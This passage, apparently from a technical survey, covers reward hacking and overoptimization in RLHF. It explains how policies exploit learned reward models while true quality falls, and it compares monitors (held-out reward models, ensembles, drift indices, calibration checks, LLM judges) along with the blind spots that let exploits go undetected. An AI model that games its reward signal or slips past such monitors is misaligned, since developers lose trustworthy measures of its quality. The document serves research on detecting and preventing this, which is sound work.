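The reward curve alone would have shown the collapse, but not the 900 steps of reward hacking before it. In another run, with GRPO instead of PPO, the raw score kept rising from about step 1,700 to step 4,200 while the win rate fell from 68% to 52%. The score never collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward curve would have thought the model was steadily improving. Qwen3-4B-Base, however, showed no sustained reward hacking with either algorithm.

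To check the judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses themselves. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. Their judgments gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano. But all the pairs came from a run with PAR, in which the policy's win rate rose steadily. The check does not show how well GPT-5-nano judges responses from a policy that has learned to exploit its reward model, which is when a monitoring judge matters most.

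### A second reward model trained on held-out data

Bai and colleagues' split-data check needs no new labels. Two reward models are each trained on half of the comparisons. The policy trains against the "train" reward model, and both models score its responses. In their experiment, the two scores separated after about 150,000 training samples, and they took this as a sign that the policy had overoptimized against the train reward model.

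They repeated the test with seven sizes of policy and reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. They considered the results inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same way.

When the train and test reward models share errors, the gap between their scores understates how much the train reward model overestimates quality. In the best-of-n example from the previous section, quality and error each had a variance of 1, and the best of 16 responses had an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25. Suppose that the 2.50 comes from the train reward model, and that half of the error variance is common to both reward models and half is specific to each. The expected score from the test reward model is then 2.50 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 1.88. The gap between the two scores is 0.63, half of the overestimate.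 If the reward models shared all their errors, the gap would be zero and the overestimate would still be 1.25.

A growing gap between the two reward models' scores is good evidence that the policy is exploiting errors, but agreement is only weak evidence that the policy is improving. The developer should compare how much each score has changed since the start of the run, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point. A drawback of this method is that each reward model trains on only half of the comparisons.

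### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble combines several reward models, which typically differ in their random seeds, training settings or data. The developer can train the policy on their average score and watch how widely their scores spread. A wide spread suggests that the training comparisons did not determine the score well, as can happen with rare or unfamiliar responses.

Fu and colleagues summarise two early studies, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles reduce overoptimization but that correlated errors can persist. The title of the Eisenstein paper says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

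Ensemble members share errors because their training data and starting model are often the same. If labellers usually preferred the longer answer, every member trained on those comparisons can learn to reward length. Members that start from the same pretrained language model may also extrapolate in the same way to responses that no labeller has seen. Training them with different random seeds changes neither the comparisons nor the pretrained model.

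Suppose that each of k members has an error variance of v and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. Then

error variance of the average = v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

average variance between members = v · (1 − ρ)

If an ensemble has five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has 84% of a single member's error variance, and adding more members cannot reduce this below 80%. The variance between members is only 20% of a single member's error variance, so the ensemble looks much more certain than it should.

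Training can make disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble a less useful sign of overestimated rewards. If the reward includes a penalty for disagreement, the policy learns to avoid responses that the models score differently. Any overestimates it still exploits are then mostly ones that the models share, which disagreement cannot reveal.

Fu and colleagues tested a related method, WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. WARM gives no measure of disagreement, but the test shows how far combining reward models helps. They averaged five reward models, trained with different seeds and learning rates, and used the result to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model. After one pass through the prompts, the policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 61% against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as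 judge. The policy trained on a single reward model's raw scores won 0.1%, and the one trained with PAR won 71%. Combining reward models delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it, since WARM's win rate on the test prompts declined during a second pass. PAR's stayed fairly stable.

### The balance between several scores

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) look for drift in a reward model that compares responses along three learned dimensions instead of giving each response a single score. The dimensions have no labels, but the researchers interpret them as roughly helpfulness versus verbosity, accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness.

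For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the software calculates how much they vary on each of three dimensions. It then converts the variances into shares that add up to 1. The drift index is the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of the run. If the shares start at one third each, the index reaches 0.2 when one dimension accounts for about 65% of the variance. Above 0.2, a controller gives less weight to dimensions whose share has grown and more to those whose share has shrunk. It also strengthens the KL penalty.

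Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs, or passes through the prompts, with and without the controller. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as the judge:

| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
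| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

By the fifth epoch, the controller had a large advantage with both the smaller reward model (10.9 points) and the larger one (8.7 points). These gaps don't measure calibration, though, because the index depends only on how the variance is divided between dimensions. If the reward model overrates the same responses on all three dimensions, the shares of variance may not change at all.

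The results also leave it unclear whether the index works as an early warning. With the larger reward model and no controller, the win rate fell by 3 points between the second and third epochs. The index was 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, well below the trigger of 0.2, and reached 0.27 by the end of the fifth. It may have briefly crossed 0.2 before the third epoch ended, but the end-of-epoch figures do not show this. If the controller never acted during the first three epochs, something else, such as chance variation between runs, must explain why the run with the controller was 3.7 points ahead at that stage.

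A low trigger causes false alarms. With a trigger of 0.05, the win rate after three epochs was 52.4%, slightly worse than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that good training can also concentrate variance on one dimension, because some prompts call for more of one quality. Small groups of responses also add noise. With the larger reward model and the controller on, the index was 0.09 with two responses per prompt and 0.03 with eight.

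Another difficulty is that the index uses the variation between responses, not their average. If every response becomes equally verbose, the variance on the dimension that rewards verbosity falls, and the controller would then give that dimension more weight even though it should get less.

### Calibration on the policy's own samples

To measure on-policy calibration, a developer scores the policy's current responses, checks which are correct and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score. On tasks with an answer key, this can cover every training sample. On open-ended tasks, the developer can instead compare predicted preference probabilities with the choices of human labellers or a judge.

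Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated, its scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the developer labels 100 responses, ten in each of ten bins. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 labels, it would produce about 0.01. Each checkpoint should therefore have the same number of labels, because the higher ECE from a smaller sample could be mistaken for drift.

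Bai and colleagues checked pairwise calibration on held-out comparisons from the same distribution as the training data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Calibration was worse at higher scores, which they believe was due to a lack of comparisons between high-quality responses. They warned that higher rewards during training do not necessarily mean better performance.

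Fu and colleagues found a similar limit with current policies. They compared the average PAR reward, which is the predicted probability of beating the starting model, with the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, after which it predicted the win rate poorly. They used 256 test prompts, so each measured win rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

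### Two reasons why on-policy ECE can rise

ECE depends on how many responses receive each score and on how accurate the responses with that score are. It can therefore rise because the policy moves to scores that were always unreliable, or because the relation between score and quality changes. The following invented example starts with a reward model that is overconfident only at a score of 0.9. Runs X and Y show two ways in which its ECE could rise to 0.15:

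| | Start: share | Start: correct | Run X: share | Run X: correct | Run Y: share | Run Y: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 | 10% | 65% | 60% | 65% | 10% | 65% |
| Score 0.6 | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Score 0.3 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 21% |
| All responses | 100% | 45.5% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| ECE | 0.025 | | 0.15 | | 0.15 | |

In run X, accuracy at each score level stays the same, but the policy writes many more responses that score 0.9. The policy has improved, but by less than its average score suggests. In run Y, the share of responses at each score stays the same, but accuracy falls at scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The average score remains 0.48, so the reward curve is flat while the policy gets worse.

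A developer can tell the two apart in four steps:

1. Sample responses to the same prompts from an early and a late checkpoint, and score them with the same reward model.
2. Label a similar number of responses at each score level. High scores are rare early in a run, so a purely random sample would contain too few of them.
3. Compare the accuracy at each score level between the two checkpoints.
4. If both the shares and the accuracies have changed, recalculate the late ECE with the early accuracies. The rise that remains comes from the new shares, and the rest comes from the changed relation between score and quality.

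With 100 labels per level at each checkpoint, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. To illustrate step 4, suppose a run ends with the shares of run X and the accuracies of run Y. Its ECE is 0.219, up from 0.025 early in the run. With the new shares but the early accuracies, the ECE would be 0.15, so the new shares account for 0.125 of the rise and the changed accuracies for the other 0.069.

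The two runs need different remedies. In run X, a correction fitted at the start, which replaces 0.9 with 0.65, would keep ECE at zero for the whole run. In run Y, the same correction would fail, and the developer would need labels on new responses.

The calibration argument in the previous section implies that, on a given prompt, best-of-n can produce only run X's pattern, while gradient updates can also produce run Y's. When the developer pools many prompts, accuracy at a score level can also change because hard prompts supply more of the responses at that level. Measuring accuracy separately on easy and hard prompts avoids confusing this effect with a change on individual prompts.

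Published results rarely let readers compare a reward model's calibration at the same score early and late in a run. Bai and colleagues found poor calibration at high scores even on fixed data, which suggests that those scores were unreliable from the start. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the highest scores generally came late in training, so their figures do not show whether the reward model already overrated responses with a predicted probability above 0.8 early in the run or began to overrate them as the policy changed.

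The developer can monitor the shares without any labels. In an early version of their project, Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with those of the labelled comparisons. The policy's scores were within the usual range on helpfulness prompts but at the extreme upper end on harmlessness prompts. The policy was also giving exaggerated replies to sensitive questions; for example, it recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. An average over all prompts could have hidden the difference between the two types of prompt. Other statistics, such as maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two sets of samples, can show that the responses have changed. None of these measures shows whether the scores have become less accurate.

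### Calibration over 25,600 training samples

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured on-policy calibration directly in the 100-step run described earlier. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Calibrated Decision Rewards (RLCDR), uses a judge model with about 26 billion parameters. Given a problem and a response, the judge outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. The software queries the judge twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and averages the results. It then corrects the probability with two parameters, which Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and froze before training.

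The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, trained on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 samples. In a second run, the reward came from a "softmax judge", the language model on which the RLCDR judge was built. The softmax judge received the same question and the same kind of correction, but its probabilities came from its ordinary next-token predictions.

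| On-policy, whole run | RLCDR | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Much of the ECE in both runs came from scores that were too low on average. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average score and accuracy. For RLCDR, that gap was roughly 0.05, and the ECE was 0.074. Subtracting the group average cancels an error shared by all answers to a problem.

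This may be one reason why halving the ECE made little clear difference to the policy. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% before training to 76.8% with RLCDR and 75.5% with the softmax judge, and the difference between the two could be chance (p = 0.16). Another reason, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor, is that the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups, so better ranking of right over wrong answers could not help there. When exactly one of the eight was right, RLCDR ranked it first 59% of the time and the softmax judge 52%.

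The experiment also shows that longer answers alone are not enough to diagnose reward hacking. With RLCDR, the average answer on MATH500 grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. In a control run that used the answer key as the reward, it grew to 1,049.

Calibration was worse in a separate 50-step run on 1,758 hard problems, each of which the original policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward in this run also included credit for partial progress. The judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and ECE was 0.11. The judge still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89.

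A change in the proportion of correct answers could explain much of this. About 36% of the answers used to fit the correction were right. If the judge's scores for right answers and for wrong answers stay distributed as before, but the share of right answers falls to 17%, the odds of being right at every score are multiplied by 0.36. An answer with a score of 0.5 would then be right only 27% of the time. On the full training set, the policy probably solved far more than 36% of the problems, so by the same reasoning the scores should be too low, as they were in the main run.

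A frozen judge can become underconfident simply because the policy improves. The relation between score and quality changes, as in run Y, but in a harmless direction. ECE can rise whether the scores are too high or too low, so the developer needs to know which it is before attributing the rise to reward hacking.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but have not tested it. On a fixed set of programming answers, refitting with 100 labels reduced the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

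The evidence from the main run is limited to one run per reward, on mathematics only, and the researchers' company built the judge. The judge is also about 15 times as large as the policy, which may make it harder to exploit. The researchers report one ECE for all 100 steps together, and show only the average gap between reward and accuracy over time. That gap could stay flat even if growing overconfidence at high scores cancelled growing underconfidence at low ones. The scores from Bai and colleagues' two reward models diverged only after almost six times as many samples as this run used, although their models and tasks were very different.

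### Choosing between the instruments

The automatic checks can run at every checkpoint, and a sudden change in any of their results is a good reason to collect human labels. Some human labels should also be collected on a fixed schedule, because the automatic checks can all miss the same error.

| Instrument | New labels needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on current responses | Many, at each checkpoint | Any gap between scores and human judgement | Errors that people do not notice, and small or sudden changes between rounds of labelling |
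| Gold reward model or language-model judge | None, apart from checks on the judge | Falling quality while the training score rises | Errors that the judge shares with the reward model |
| Second reward model on held-out data | None | Exploitation of errors specific to one half of the data | Errors that both halves of the data or both models share |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | None | Responses whose scores the comparisons do not determine well | Confident errors that all members share |
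| Drift index over several dimensions | None | A change in how responses vary across dimensions | Errors that leave the balance unchanged; it can also react to good training |
| On-policy ECE and Brier score | An answer key, or labels at each checkpoint | Scores that are too high or too low for current responses | The cause of the error, unless the developer compares accuracy at each score level over time |

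## Reward models that are updated during the run

A developer can retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. In iterated RLHF, people compare responses from the current policy, the developer trains a new reward model on their choices and trains the policy against it, and the cycle repeats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues with the first use of this method. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward model was poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had few comparisons to train it on. A better policy produces more responses of that quality for people to compare.

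Retraining the reward model provides labels on current responses, but the model can forget what it learned from earlier comparisons, and the scale of its scores can change. A critic trained on the old scores keeps predicting them for a while after the update.

### Forgetting earlier comparisons

Forgetting can occur even with unlimited labels. Take the length-based reward model from the A/B/C example, where B is longer and better than A, and C is the longest and the worst. In each round, the developer fits the weight to unlimited comparisons and then trains the policy, beginning again from the starting policy, until it reaches the ideal KL-penalised policy for β = 0.13. The table compares a developer who uses only the latest policy's comparisons with one who pools the comparisons from all rounds:

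| Round | Latest only: weight | A / B / C | True reward | Pooled: weight | A / B / C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 5 / 34 / 61% | 0.73 | 0.33 | 5 / 34 / 61% | 0.73 |
| 2 | −1.30 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 1.00 | −0.36 | 97 / 3 / 0% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0.01 | −0.30 | 95 / 5 / 0% | 1.05 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 1.00 | −0.22 | 90 / 10 / 0% | 1.09 |

When the reward model is trained on only the latest comparisons, the policy swings between A and C. After round 2, the policy writes almost nothing but A, so the next comparisons rarely include C. The reward model then learns from the rare A–B pairs that longer is better, and the policy goes back to C. Pooling comparisons across rounds keeps the early evidence against C in the training data. By round 7, the policy trained on pooled comparisons has a true reward of 1.34, slightly above the starting policy's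 1.30.

Wolf and colleagues connect this kind of cycle to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's responses, produces the same reward model. In the example, a weight of about 0.07 is stable in this sense.

A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates the last condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. A stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to changes in the reward model. With β = 1 in the example, the weight settles at about 0.2 even if the developer uses only the latest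 comparisons.

### New scales, old critics and similar responses

Each new reward model also has its own zero point. Suppose the new version scores every response 3 points higher than the old one. In the blue-sky example, the critic's forecast at the prompt was 1.1, so the two responses had advantages of 0.9 and −0.6. Until the critic adapts, their advantages are 3.9 and 2.4, and each update reinforces whichever response the policy writes. With λ = 1, the effects of the 3-point shift cancel on average but add a lot of noise to the updates, which is one reason to reset the critic after each retraining, as Ackermann and colleagues do.

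If an update to the reward model changes the spread of its scores, the effect is like changing β, the KL penalty coefficient. Scoring the same responses with the old and new versions of the reward model reveals such changes.

Late in a run, the policy's responses to a prompt can also become so similar that comparisons between them provide little information for training the reward model. In the length-based model, the information a comparison provides about the weight is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in length. If the typical difference halves, the developer needs about four times as many labels to estimate the weight as precisely.

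### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF with small models and a simulated labeller. The policy was Pythia-410M, and the reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and measured the results. The experiment had four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model chose the better one.
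2. A new reward model trained on comparisons for five epochs. It always started from the same base model, not from the previous reward model.
3. The policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001).
4. Every 300 steps, the policy answered 2,000 new prompts, and both reward models scored the answers.

Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. The one that used only the latest data and restarted the policy each round had four.

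With pooled data and a restarted policy, the gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Gains flattened after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but in the fourth round the restarted policies kept a positive gold score at that distance.

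Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest comparisons, or an equal sample from each round that kept the total constant, also improved greatly on the first round, but not as much as pooling. The equal sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Allowing the same prompt to appear twice in the sample made almost no difference.

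A reward model trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first one, so its improvement must come from which responses were compared. The extra gain from pooling could simply come from having four times as many comparisons by the last round, as Wolf and colleagues suggest. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have tested this, but they do not report doing so. The large swings in the length-based example did not appear here, perhaps because even a small neural network can represent more than length.

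Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling the data from those rounds. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or parameters of all the versions did about as well as using the latest version. With the 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched pooling the data. However, both methods require running every version during policy training, so they need more compute with each round.

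### Where the policy should restart

Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways to start the policy in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies that continued from the latest one overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same rule for sampling comparisons but restarted from the original model improved in every round.

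An improved reward model may fail to correct such a policy because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces. Long optimization makes the responses less varied. If every sampled response has the same flaw, a reward model that penalises the flaw gives them all similar scores, and the policy has little to learn from.

A third option, linear interpolation towards initialisation (LITI), starts the next round from parameters interpolated between the previous round's initial and final policies. Results improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

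Ackermann and colleagues had better results when they retrained the reward model in the middle of a run. This may be because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps with almost no penalty before each retraining, and many policies had already overoptimized by then. A developer who wants to keep the current policy should therefore retrain the reward model before the policy's quality starts to fall. Restarting the policy in each round is safer but discards its progress.

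These effects may be larger or smaller in practice, because the simulated labeller's labels are always consistent and reward models this small are unusually easy to exploit.

### Comparing distributions of scores

The average gold and learned scores could agree even if the two models treated the best responses very differently. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of scores, in two steps. They first shifted and rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since such changes do not affect which policies a reward model ranks higher. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

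MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two scores from one model, b and b′ are two from the other, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, scores are as similar between models as within each model, so the MMD is zero.

Suppose the learned model gives half the responses a standardised score of 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model gives 80% of them 0.5 and the rest −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With k = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average of k is 0.57 for pairs of learned scores, 0.69 for pairs of gold scores and 0.54 for pairs with one of each, so MMD² is about 0.17. It is above zero because the gold model scores most responses slightly above average and a few far below, while the learned model splits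 them evenly.

In every round, the MMD was low while the policy stayed near the responses that the reward model had trained on, then rose as the policy moved away, so each retraining only delayed the mismatch. The rise was fastest in the first round.

MMD can also miss disagreements between the two models, because it compares their sets of scores without matching them response by response. If the learned model gives 1 to half the responses and −1 to the rest, and the gold model does the opposite, the MMD is zero even though the models disagree about every response. Standardising the scores also removes any general overestimate, so MMD can't detect it. Developers should therefore use MMD alongside ranking accuracy and the gap between average scores.

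### Labels without people: the circularity objection

New human labels are expensive, so some methods label comparisons automatically. However, a reward model that labels its own training pairs may just reinforce its existing errors.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows how this could happen. Suppose two responses score 0.2 and 0, which implies a 55% chance that people prefer the first. If labellers do choose it 55% of the time, their labels raise the difference with a strength of 0.45 in those cases and lower it with a strength of 0.55 in the other 45%, so on average it stays at 0.2. If the reward model supplies the labels instead, it always chooses the first response, so every update raises the difference. The ranking stays the same, but the implied probability climbs towards 100% and the policy trains as if β had fallen.

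Labels of this kind can still be useful if they are more accurate than the reward model usually is. In the example where quality and error are independent and have equal variance, the score ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If the software takes only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, the highest-scoring one is truly better about 96% of the time. Training on such pairs can average out random errors in individual scores, but it can't remove a consistent error. If the reward model overrates apologies, for example, the top response will often apologise, and the new label will reinforce the mistake.

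### R2M: adding the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, labels pairs in this way but gives the reward model an additional input, the policy's hidden states. These are lists of numbers that the policy computes to represent the text at each token. An added attention layer selects information from the hidden states of the policy's last layer and mixes it into the reward model's summary of the response. This information gets more weight as training proceeds, up to 40% in the runs with Llama-3-8B. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected response. It trains only the attention layer and the output layer on these pairs, which keeps the extra computation low.

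The hidden states contain information that can help distinguish responses that exploit the reward model from normal ones. The researchers sorted responses to 100 prompts into these two groups by hand. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups.

Several control runs bear on the circularity objection. All of those below use RLOO. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the summary figures are win rates against the dataset's summaries:

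| Reward model | Chat, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained in advance on labelled preference pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Output layer trained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Training the reward model on its own labels without the hidden states slightly improved the chat result but lowered the summary result by more than 8 points, although the paper's text describes this variant as better than the frozen reward model. That drop partly supports the objection. R2M did better on both tasks, and replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% when frozen to 77.4% or 78.6% after R2M training, depending on the policy, which would not happen if the training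 only confirmed existing errors.

The controls do not establish whether R2M's benefit comes from following the policy as it changes, from the extra trainable layer, or from access to a second language model's representation of the text. A run with hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would separate the first explanation from the other two, but the paper does not report one.

R2M also includes a term meant to deal with responses that have become too similar. For each group, the software standardises the scores, converts them into shares that add up to 1 and trains the reward model to make those shares less even by lowering their entropy. According to the paper, this widens the gaps between scores. Because the scores are standardised, however, multiplying every gap by ten leaves the entropy unchanged, and only the pattern of the scores matters. With eight responses, the entropy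 is 1.75 if four score high and four low, but 1.06 if one stands above seven equal ones. The term therefore encourages the reward model to single out one response, whether or not it is really better. Removing the term lowered the chat win rate to 32.3%, so it did help in that experiment. But the paper does not measure calibration error, and both this term and the model's own labels tend to make a reward model more confident than the evidence justifies.

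### Mutual-Taught: treating the newer answer as better

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead label answers by which policy wrote them. After each policy update, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the reward model trains on pairs with the new policy's answer labeled as better. These labels can contradict the reward model's own scores. The software drops a pair only if the new answer scores lower than the old one by more than one standard deviation.

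The labels are still indirectly circular, because the new policy learned from the old reward model. They are right only while training against that reward model improves the policy. In the A/B/C example, the policy's true reward first rises and then falls. When the two responses in a pair are of different kinds, the newer one is truly better 64% of the time during the rise but only 19% during the fall. During the fall, the method would therefore teach the reward model to prefer long, wrong answers, just when it most needs correcting.

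In Mutual-Taught, Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model, and updated the reward model between the two policy iterations. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first iteration and 54.1% after the second. Iterative DPO with a frozen reward model reached 33.6%, 43.4% and 47.2% in three iterations. Updating the reward model can't explain all of the advantage, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first iteration, before any update. Mutual-Taught also selects the best checkpoint in each iteration, and the learning rates differed.

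Better evidence comes from using the updated reward models to train another policy, Mistral-7B. Its win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the reward model after one update and 46.8% after two. The benefit of the updates therefore extended beyond the policy the reward model had been trained with. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, but all of that gain came from the reasoning category. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 98.2%.

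Their comparison of training data addresses both circularity and forgetting. The full method mixed old-versus-new pairs with pairs labelled by the original reward model. With only the reward model's labels, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.3 points lower, so those labels were a poor substitute for the old-versus-new pairs. The win rate fell less when only old-versus-new pairs were used, but the reward model became slightly less accurate on RewardBench. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original labels protect against forgetting, much as pooled data do in iterated RLHF.

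They also tested what happens over more iterations. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the new policy's answers to the previous policy's, next to the AlpacaEval 2.0 result, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Iteration | Reward model prefers the new policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth iteration, the reward model still rated the new policy as better, but the policy scored 4.6 points lower in GPT-4's judgements. A rule that stops training when the reward model's preference falls below 60% would have caught this decline. But the rule relies on the reward model that the policy may be exploiting, so a stronger exploit could have kept the preference above 60% while quality fell.

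### DIAL: keeping the human labels and matching the responses

Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL), from Wu and Choudhury's *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), updates the reward model without new labels. It keeps training the model on the original human comparisons while also showing it unlabelled responses from the current policy. A second output learns to tell the labelled responses from the new ones by their internal representations, and the reward model learns to make those representations indistinguishable. The hope is that the features that separate good from bad among the old responses will then also do so among the new ones.

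This avoids circular labels, but it provides no evidence about whether the new responses are good, and matching can go wrong when the proportions of good and bad responses change. In the A/B/C example, the starting policy writes C 5% of the time and the policy after the first round writes it 61% of the time. To make the two sets indistinguishable, the reward model would have to represent more than half of the new responses as another kind, mostly C as A. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar risk, that the reward model may use a shortcut that aligns the two sets and fits the old labels without transferring the right concept.

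They also prove that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far one must move to match the other. But the theorem does not guarantee that the method works, because this distance is between the texts themselves, and the reward model can only change its representations of them.

In experiments on fixed data, DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the responses were in Korean, Thai or Chinese. When training a policy, Wu and Choudhury updated the reward model after every epoch of PPO. The prompts were potentially harmful questions that the policy should either answer or refuse, so the true reward was easy to check. Over three seeds, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a frozen reward model. The test is narrow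 because it covers only the choice between answering and refusing, not finer differences in quality.

### When the policy is its own judge

The judge depends even more on the policy when the same model writes and judges the responses, as Agnihotri and Kapoor say is the case for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2. Every policy update also changes the judge, even if no training example involves judging. If the policy learns to write fluent but unsupported explanations, the same update may make the judge penalize them less.

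When the judge is updated during the run, a rising average score is hard to interpret, because the responses may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses with each new version of the judge would reveal general leniency. Paired comparisons, like those in Kimi K3's tournament, cancel leniency that applies equally to all responses. Neither method removes a growing preference for a particular style. To detect that, the developer needs a signal from outside the training loop, such as a frozen judge, human labels or tasks with checkable answers.

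Shi and colleagues include one method of this type, Meta-Rewarding, as a baseline. They trained the policy to judge responses, using examples from GPT-4o, and then had it judge its own. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 34.2%, 36.4% and 37.5% over three iterations, a much smaller gain than that of iterative DPO with a separate reward model. They argue that self-judging needs a strong base model. Their test used a model with 8 billion parameters and their own adaptation of a competing method, so it is weak evidence about much larger models like DeepSeek-V4.

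### Replacing the reference model between rounds

A training method can also drift because its reference model changes. In iterative DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next, so the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the starting model. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its ideal policy, T rounds aim at

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

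This is the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/T. In the blue-sky example with β = 1, the share of the better response rises from 40% to 75%, 93% and then 98% over three rounds. If the score difference is a mistake, its effect grows just as fast.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to slow this accumulation by using a weighted average of the parameters of all earlier policies as the next reference model. They learn the weights from preference pairs, with an added term that keeps the weight from concentrating on one policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on conversations from a helpfulness dataset. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the policy's new responses, and they flipped 10% of the labels to simulate noise.

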